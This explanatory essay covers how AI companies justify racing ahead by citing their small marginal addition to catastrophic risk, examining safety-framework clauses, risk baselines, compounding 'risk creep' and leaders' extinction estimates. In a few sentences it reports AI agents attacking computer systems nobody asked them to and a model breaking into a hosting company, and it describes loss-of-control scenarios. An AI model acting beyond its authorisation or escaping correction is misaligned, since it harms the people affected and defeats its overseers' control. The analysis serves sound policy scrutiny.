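# Why decision-makers discount small additions to catastrophic risk in the AI race

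## What the argument from a small added risk says

The AI company Anthropic kept a clause from the previous year in the May 2025 version of its policy on catastrophic risk. Under the clause, it might lower its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without comparable protections, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, but similar reasoning is common among the companies and governments competing to build advanced AI. Many of their leaders accept that the technology could cause a catastrophe. They justify going ahead by arguing that their own part in the danger is slight, that someone else would play the same part if they withdrew, or that the world is safer with them in the competition.

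People call this competition an AI race because the fear of falling behind gives each participant a reason to move faster. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes the participants as "labs, companies and countries" and reports that industry insiders think their race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead the race, building AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

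In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe harms advanced AI might cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The two kinds of catastrophe discussed most often are mass-casualty attacks and loss of control. In the first, a model might give people with no more than an undergraduate science degree enough help to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. In the second, AI systems act on goals nobody intended, and people can no longer stop or correct them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names both, along with cyberattacks, and cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident did little damage, but Amodei fears that more capable, equally misaligned agents could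 have caused a catastrophe.

### One increment, several descriptions

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of human extinction from AI is 10%, and that one company's decision to train a more powerful model would raise it to 10.5%. Both percentages are absolute risks, meaning the total probability of the catastrophe from all sources. The company's marginal risk is how much its decision changes the absolute risk compared with a baseline, which here is a world in which the company holds back and nothing else changes. The marginal risk is therefore half a percentage point, a relative increase of 5% over the existing risk. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. With 8.2 billion people alive, an extra 0.5-percentage-point chance that all of them die comes to 0.005 × 8.2 billion, or 41 million expected deaths.

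| Description | Without the decision | With the decision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 10% | 10.5% | Half a percentage point, or a relative increase of 5% |
| Probability of survival | 90% | 89.5% | A relative fall of about 0.6% |
| Expected deaths | 820 million | 861 million | 41 million |

All three rows are accurate, but they leave very different impressions. A company could truthfully tell the public that the odds of survival would barely change, while a critic could say that the expected death toll is roughly the population of Canada.

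The figure of 41 million deaths is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, AI kills either everyone or nobody. The average matters to anyone who thinks that a 1 in 200 chance of killing everybody is about as bad as the certainty of killing one person in 200. Not everyone reasons that way about extreme outcomes, but the idea is familiar inside the industry. In its February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic defined expected damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all the harms. It said that it sometimes made rough estimates of expected damages when choosing which dangers to prioritize.

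The relative increase is an odd measure for this purpose because it shrinks as the background risk grows. Adding half a percentage point raises a 1% risk by 50% but a 50% risk by only 1%, although the added expected loss is 41 million deaths in both cases. A developer that judges its contribution by its share of the total risk will therefore look better the more reckless its rivals are, even if its own conduct and the harm it adds stay the same.

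Developers have at least as much room for choice in setting the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, lists several that a developer might use: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen may add a great deal of risk compared with what the novice could find online in 2023, but almost none compared with an equally capable rival model that anyone can already use without restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained both comparisons. Its test for weapons capability used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline, so that the company could see how much risk the current generation of models was creating, while its clause on lowering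 safeguards depended on the behaviour of rivals.

Measuring risk against a baseline is often sensible. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, the absolute risk from a model is hard to quantify, but a comparison between two models may still be informative. They object to using competitors as the baseline. A developer can also assess absolute risk without a precise number. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its models added little to the risk that other developers' systems already posed of helping experts develop novel biological weapons. It also judged that this risk would be low across the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Under the second test, a developer gains no advantage from its competitors' carelessness. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026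 report again covered both absolute and marginal risk.

### Three arguments and what each one assumes

The small-share argument is that one's own contribution is acceptable because it is small compared with the total. People who make it concede that the marginal risk is above zero, so their case depends on what counts as small. If the comparison is with the total, the argument shares the oddity of relative increases, and a large enough total would excuse almost any contribution. If the comparison is with a level of risk that society ought to tolerate, somebody has to state that level, and it is far from obvious that an added half a percentage point of extinction risk would fall below it. Small contributions also add up. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company reasonably judges its own addition to be slight and nobody notices the sum.

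In its clause, Anthropic expected its added risk to be small because a rival had already created the danger. That follows only if the rival's model makes Anthropic's safeguards redundant. Williams and colleagues argue that, for a terrorist seeking help with a weapon, three things would have to be true: the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it without much trouble, and gains nothing from using the two models together. They doubt the first two and think the third unlikely. The inference is weaker still for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system is a second opportunity for disaster. If two models each had a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped could be nearly 2%.

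According to the replacement argument, refraining changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing. If that is true, the marginal risk is zero, however terrible the technology. The premise is entirely about what others would do. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Amodei makes the same argument about countries, writing that a decision not to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

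To be complete, a replacement has to arrive just as soon and be just as dangerous, and both conditions are hard to meet. If rivals would need an extra year to build the same model, then holding back delays it by a year, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A company also cannot treat its rivals' speed as fixed, because its own choices affect that speed. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be helping other developers advance, because they can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods or attract money once it has shown that powerful models sell. It added that the overall effect of faster development on risk was unclear.

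Defenders of the net-benefit argument claim that their taking part lowers the total risk rather than adding to it, because they are more careful than those who would otherwise lead. Amodei gives the most developed version in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that by building carefully, Anthropic could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" without the company. The reduction would come partly from other firms adopting safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and partly from competition for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take much more interest in it.

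The premises here are that the company is safer than its rivals and that its good influence outweighs the speed it adds to the race. Amodei concedes that there is a tradeoff, because a leading company has more influence on the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". If both premises are true, the company adds no risk overall, so there is none to excuse. Otherwise it may add a lot, and nothing in the argument shows that the amount is small.

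In practice people combine the three arguments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification for its 2026 policy was a collective action problem, in which the result depends on what everyone does and no one can secure it alone. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the field advanced, and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. The claim that others would continue belongs to the replacement argument, and the claim about responsible developers belongs to the net-benefit argument. These two arguments are in some tension. If a worse company would take one's place, withdrawing does change something, and if one's example can improve how rivals behave, their behaviour is not fixed. Yet the policy defines marginal risk analysis by reference to "the risks unavoidably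 posed by other AI systems". Every developer can describe the others' risks this way, and each then counts as unavoidable the risks that the rest are choosing to run, perhaps for the same reason.

### Why decision-makers might discount the increment

Decision-makers may think the total risk is small, in which case a leader who goes ahead is acting consistently with that estimate. Anthropic rated the current risks from its models as low in February 2026, and in November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". A low estimate doesn't by itself settle whether to go ahead, since even a 0.1% chance of extinction comes to 8.2 million expected deaths. But the explanation can be tested, because if it is right, leaders whose estimates rise should change course. Amodei says Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that building AI safely was possible.

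A second possibility is that decision-makers misperceive small increases in risk. An increase from 10% to 10.5% may feel like nothing, particularly to someone already used to the 10%. If so, a leader who would refuse to cause 41 million expected deaths might accept the same decision when an adviser describes it as adding half a percentage point of risk, and changing the description should change the choice.

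Private gain can explain the discounting without any such error. A leader can judge the added risk accurately and still accept it because a few people get the profit, power or prestige while others bear nearly all of the expected loss, although in the example the leader's own chance of dying also rises by half a percentage point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and notes that Anthropic, while calling for a slower pace, was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Williams and colleagues observe that safeguards take time and money, though no company's policy includes competitive disadvantage as a reason for weakening them. Amodei, however, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its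 mission. If private gain drives the discounting, people with no stake in a company should discount the risk much less than its executives do.

The argument may also be sound in the company's case. If a rival would train an equally dangerous model at the same moment, the company would save no one by holding back, and a disinterested regulator with the same information would reach the same conclusion. More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A person who stands to gain from going ahead has a motive to settle on a low estimate of the risk, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure may strengthen a company's tendency to overrate its own safety measures.

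Company policies and leaders' statements show the reasons leaders give, and researchers can compare these with what the companies did to check whether leaders who call the danger grave act as though they believe it. Motives are harder to determine, because a sincere believer in the replacement argument and a cynic could sign the same policy. Government records help most with older races, where historians can sometimes establish whether the feared rival was in fact going ahead.

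Probability theory gives the size of one contribution to a risk once someone has specified the total risk and how the contributions combine. Ethicists ask whether a small or replaceable contribution excuses anyone. Economists can use models of races to work out when players who understand the risks would take them anyway, in which case misperception may not be needed to explain their behavior. Experimenters can test for misperception directly by describing the same added risk to people in different words, although they rarely test chief executives and can never reproduce the stakes of extinction. Judges and safety regulators, who usually have no share in the profits, have long had to answer defendants and firms who argue that their own share of a harm was small.

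## What AI companies' safety policies say about the risk they add

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Shanghai AI Lab. The frameworks began as voluntary, but GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have since built on them in regulating AI. Anthropic built its framework around if-then commitments, which require the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A company that wants to go ahead without those safeguards needs an exception, and the argument that the added risk is small entered Anthropic's policy through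 such exceptions.

### How Anthropic's exception grew

In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, with one narrow exception. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Even then, the company would act only in consultation with government authorities. This is a form of the net-benefit argument, since the justification for taking the risk is that it would prevent a bigger one, not that Anthropic's own addition is small.

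In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency in which it could lower its safeguards with a much more ordinary situation. It could now lower them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first, and its own models no longer had to be useful against the danger. It now justified lowering safeguards on the grounds that the risk it added would be small, but it gave no figure for "small" and no method of estimating the added risk. In exchange, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

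Anthropic kept this clause, in a footnote, through its 2025 revisions. GovAI calls it an "escape clause" and points out that it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Yet Anthropic opened the May 2025 version by calling it a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause catastrophic harm until adequate protections were in place. Many readers took the promise to pause as binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them.

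Version 3, of February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". GovAI describes another justification: the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,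 because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

In the policy itself, Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It wrote that the earlier versions had aimed at an acceptable absolute risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Given the footnote, that is not quite accurate. The default did change, though. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from a lower level and adopts the stricter safeguards if rivals do too, or if it has a clear lead.

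Under the old clause, doubt about rivals was a reason for Anthropic to keep its safeguards up, but under the new appendix on competitors, it leaves the company free to proceed. In the appendix, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or help to double the pace of AI progress. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. One secretive competitor is enough to keep the second promise from applying, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether either situation has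 arisen.

As GovAI stresses, Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. It committed unconditionally to keeping at least its existing defences against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, access controls, and security against theft. It also promised a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model while doing so. But security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is now only a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

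Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. This is a statement of intent and lacks the if-then form of the old commitment. The later revisions dealt with external review, the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, and employees' access to unredacted documents. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to the provisions on marginal risk, and on December 2 the company still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

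### What Anthropic must do when it relies on marginal risk

Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean "arguing that the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This describes a type of argument and doesn't specify a measurement. It is also looser than the 2024 wording, since a risk can be lower than the industry's total without being small.

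Anthropic has to make extra disclosures when two conditions hold. It must have determined that the absolute risk from systems like its own, across the industry, is high, and it must be justifying its decision to go ahead partly by marginal risk analysis. In that case its Risk Report, a regular publication on the dangers of its models, has to cover four additional matters:

- how the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of competitors
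- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building stronger ones, including benefits to safety research
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have a say in choosing its directors. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

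These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited, so it cannot report only the marginal risk. GovAI knows of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

The weakness of these requirements is that Anthropic decides whether they apply. It judges for itself whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. It still has some reason to conclude that they don't apply, although a disclosure and a board vote are far less of a burden than a pause. The policy also doesn't set a level of risk at which the directors would have to refuse. Independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, though the trust has been able to request one since April 2026. GovAI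 concludes that for now Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". It also doubts that a report that called the risk unacceptably high but defended a release would alarm the public and governments as much as a pause would.

### The clauses of other companies

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, contained no comparison with competitors when it first appeared in 2023. In the second version, of April 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's terms for dangerous levels of ability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, provided that it

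- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported the change as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rival's conduct is only the first of several conditions in the clause, which together are stricter than Anthropic's were at the time. Anthropic could act if it expected a rival to cross a threshold soon, while OpenAI had to confirm that a rival had already done so. OpenAI's last condition, that it stay more protective than the rival, also prevents a downward spiral, because a company that meets it can never become the new least safe developer. But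 the standard still depends on the least safe developer, so it is easy to meet if that developer has almost no safeguards.

This clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began replacing the framework in August 2026, after it found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The old framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI rated Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*).

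Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk compared with competitors. The table gives the policy versions in force in October 2025, when they wrote.

| Company and version | What the company compares its model with | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Whether Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
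| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer with a High or Critical system and no comparable safeguards | Whether OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How much security the model needs |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
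| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information currently available, including models anyone can download | How Microsoft rates the model's capability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the comparison to decide how strong the safeguards on a dangerous model needed to be. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used it to help decide whether a model counted as dangerous in the first place. The second use attracts less notice. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to acknowledge publicly in some way if they lowered their safeguards, but a company whose model never reaches the threshold has no safeguards to lower, so such a promise would not apply.

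Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model met the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without it. Suppose Meta and another company each build a model that could by itself guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Because the attack could happen with only one of the models, neither is critical by Meta's definition, even though together they made the attack possible. Williams and colleagues could not establish how Meta applied the test in practice. They note that Meta weighs the benefits of models below the critical threshold when it decides how to release them, which may incline it towards weaker safeguards. They add that other companies could then use Meta's models as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

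Google DeepMind made no such comparison in its first framework, published in May 2024. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the narrower claim that tight security around a model brings little benefit if the public can already get an equally capable model with weaker security. This is quite a good argument about theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if they can download an equally capable one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit the same comparison for security measures, but it is unclear whether companies may extend it to other safeguards.

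### What a company would have to verify

A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weak must assess the rival correctly. Williams and colleagues divide this assessment into three judgments and argue that each is difficult. They add that none of the frameworks explains how a company would make these judgments.

The company first has to determine that the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models, to which they have full access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while unsure whether the model required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and technical reports that leave things out, use different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried evaluating each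 other's models.

When Anthropic cannot tell whether its own model is dangerous, it assumes so as a precaution and adds safeguards. Making the same assumption about a rival's model would be risky, because it would give Anthropic grounds for removing some of its safeguards.

The company must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Rivals keep some protections secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders who see only how a model behaves may miss others, such as checks made before release. Two companies can also reach similar levels of protection by different methods, such as filtering a model's answers or training it to refuse. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, which makes it doubtful that they could rank a rival's.

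Finally, the company needs to show that lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. It would have to define what counts as a "small" or "meaningful" increase, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did, and then work out which safeguards it could relax and by how much. That depends on how users choose among models and how separate dangers combine. The answer may also differ between a terrorist misusing a model and a model escaping control.

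The clause is sound only if all three judgments are correct. If a company had an 80% chance of getting each one right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The most serious errors are overrating a rival's model, underrating the rival's safeguards and underestimating the effect of the company's own change, and each leads to weaker protection than the facts justify.

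### Baselines before and after AI

Even a company with perfect information about its rivals would have to choose a baseline against which to measure the risk it adds. In the workshop paper *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish pre-AI baselines from post-AI ones. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, in which someone planning an attack would have to rely on search engines, textbooks and experts. A post-AI baseline includes the models that other developers have already released.

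The two baselines can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% without AI, rises to 3% when one company releases a capable model with few safeguards, and rises to 3.1% when a second company releases a similar model. Together, the two models have added 2.1 percentage points to the pre-AI baseline, but the second has added only 0.1 to the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but the second company's figure is low because it released its model second. If it had released first, it might have added the two percentage points itself.

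Companies can therefore use a pre-AI baseline to measure how much danger AI has added overall, and a post-AI baseline to measure what one more release would change. Their policies don't always make clear which baseline they mean. Microsoft refers to models that anyone can download, so its baseline is clearly post-AI. Amazon's mention of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline, but Williams and colleagues point out that its "existing tools" might include other companies' models. In its current threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline includes some AI but stays fixed as new models appear.

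Whether the baseline changes over time matters at least as much as whether it includes AI. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body founded by major AI developers, warned in June 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". If companies compare each new model with the latest ones, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

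If a rule lets each release raise the total risk by up to 5% over its level at the time, the increases compound. After twenty releases, the permitted risk is about 2.65 times the original level (1.05²⁰). A risk that began at 1% could reach 2.65% without anyone breaking the rule.

The steps also grow in absolute terms. The first release may add 0.05 percentage points and the twentieth about 0.13, yet each company can truthfully report that it raised the risk by no more than 5%. Six companies that each released four models a year would reach twenty releases in ten months. If the companies had measured every release against the original 1%, the total could never have risen above 1.05%.

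None of the six companies has adopted a 5% rule, and the calculation gives the most risk that such a rule would allow. Actual risk would rise more slowly if companies did not use their full allowance, and it could fall if safeguards improved faster than capabilities. But any rule that limits each step and not the total can let risk accumulate. Vague limits such as "small" or "not meaningfully" have the same weakness, and nobody can calculate how far they would let the risk rise.

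A fixed baseline prevents the drift but grows less informative with age. Once a dangerous capability is available in a model that anyone can download, every later model with the same capability will look dangerous compared with 2023, even if withdrawing it would protect nobody. The world also changes as governments improve their defences or as information spreads without AI. A company that used only the 2023 baseline could spend its effort on a danger it can no longer affect and neglect one that its newest model has created. Using both baselines would avoid this, because the moving one would show what a particular release changes and the fixed one, combined with a stated maximum, would limit the total. Anthropic's present rules go part of the way. They require it to analyse the remaining absolute risk for each type of threat, whether or not it also compares itself with rivals, but they set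 no maximum.

### The case for the companies

The reasoning behind these clauses is strong when applied to misuse. An attacker who can choose between models has good reason to pick the one that is most helpful and has the weakest safeguards. If a capable model with no safeguards is easy to find, another company's strict filters may stop very few attacks while still turning away legitimate biologists and taking up engineers' time. Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that some safeguards reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic applies the argument to pauses as well, saying that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

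GovAI's researchers found much of this persuasive. Their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, but they came to agree that the collective action problem is real. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep.

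Anthropic's account of its first policy complicates the argument. Anthropic says the old commitments pushed it to develop better filters against weapons misuse, which it was able to put in place alone and at reasonable cost. It also says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If so, one company's strict rules changed what its rivals did. GovAI worries that other companies could now cite version 3 of the policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments without copying its transparency. It adds that a company that blames collective action problems ought to press hard for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for.

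None of this shows why a company adopted or dropped a clause. Google DeepMind may have removed a sentence in 2025 because it had changed its mind, or only to change the wording. A policy also cannot show what a company will do under pressure. The company may never use a permissive clause. Anthropic, for example, wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals move ahead, had not yet arisen. A strict clause may also constrain a company less than it appears to. While Anthropic's promise to pause still stood, GovAI's researchers already thought the company was unlikely to do so.

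## What company leaders estimate the danger to be, and what their companies did

Company leaders would not need to argue that rivals would build AI anyway if they thought it nearly harmless, and several have said the chance of disaster is substantial. In September 2025, Dario Amodei was asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure he had given before (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024).

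The most widely publicized estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Nolan (2026) describes the exchange in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. She also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". For comparison, she cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers.

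| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | October 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Machine learning researchers (typical answer) | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe | Not stated |

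These people were not all estimating the same thing. A future that goes "really, really badly" might still have humans in it. The survey also shows how much the answers depend on the question. When AI Impacts asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. That was twice the figure for AI causing such a catastrophe by any route, even though one route can't be more likely than all the routes together.

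Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting any number on the risk. He argues that people mistake a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job for an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

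This is a good reason not to treat the figures as measurements, or to conclude that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. But they are adequate for judging whether these people think the danger is negligible. Even if Hubinger's number were ten times too high, a 1% risk would still mean 82 million expected deaths. He might have been exaggerating, and many people took his post for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Yet prominent researchers outside the company gave similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor.

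So these leaders can't be going ahead because they believe the total risk is tiny. But the figures are all for absolute risk, and a person could accept any of them and still think that their own company adds almost nothing. Musk has given a different reason. After releasing a new model in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

People outside the industry are uneasy too. About half of Americans told Pew Research in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and in October 2026 the pollster AP-NORC published results titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. These polls don't give the public's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so they can't show whether people without a stake in the companies discount the risk less than executives do.

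### Low ratings for present models

Anthropic rates the risks from its own models as low, although its chief executive speaks of a 25% danger. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company set out to assess both the marginal and the absolute risk from each of four dangers. It defined absolute risk as the danger from the whole industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

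Assessing absolute risk in this way applies the old moral test of asking what would happen if everyone behaved as you do. The test makes it hard for a company to excuse itself by saying that its share of the risk is small, because the small shares of all the developers in the imagined industry are added together. But some real developers may be much less careful than Anthropic, so the real total could be high while the imagined total is low. Anthropic's "absolute" rating and Amodei's 25% are therefore estimates of different quantities.

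The ratings rose between February and August, when Anthropic published its next report. The August column follows the commentary by thezvi.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models doing serious damage on their own initiative | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Models automating research, including AI research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
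| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Calling a risk "very low" involves a good deal of judgment. Anthropic had an internal test for automated research, on which a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Its best model scored 0.613. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff and reported that none thought the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. It concluded that the risk was very low.

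METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. It said the survey was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate that research fully. The survey gave some reason to worry about this, since the median respondent estimated that the model raised productivity by 100%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

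In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic was using Model 2, a more capable system, heavily inside the company but did not plan to release it. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

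Anthropic also retroactively changed a rating from February. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), connects this change to an eleven-month gap in the filters against weapons misuse. According to thezvi, the gap let through 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people who worked for outside contractors. Anthropic's main worry was that there might be other gaps like it.

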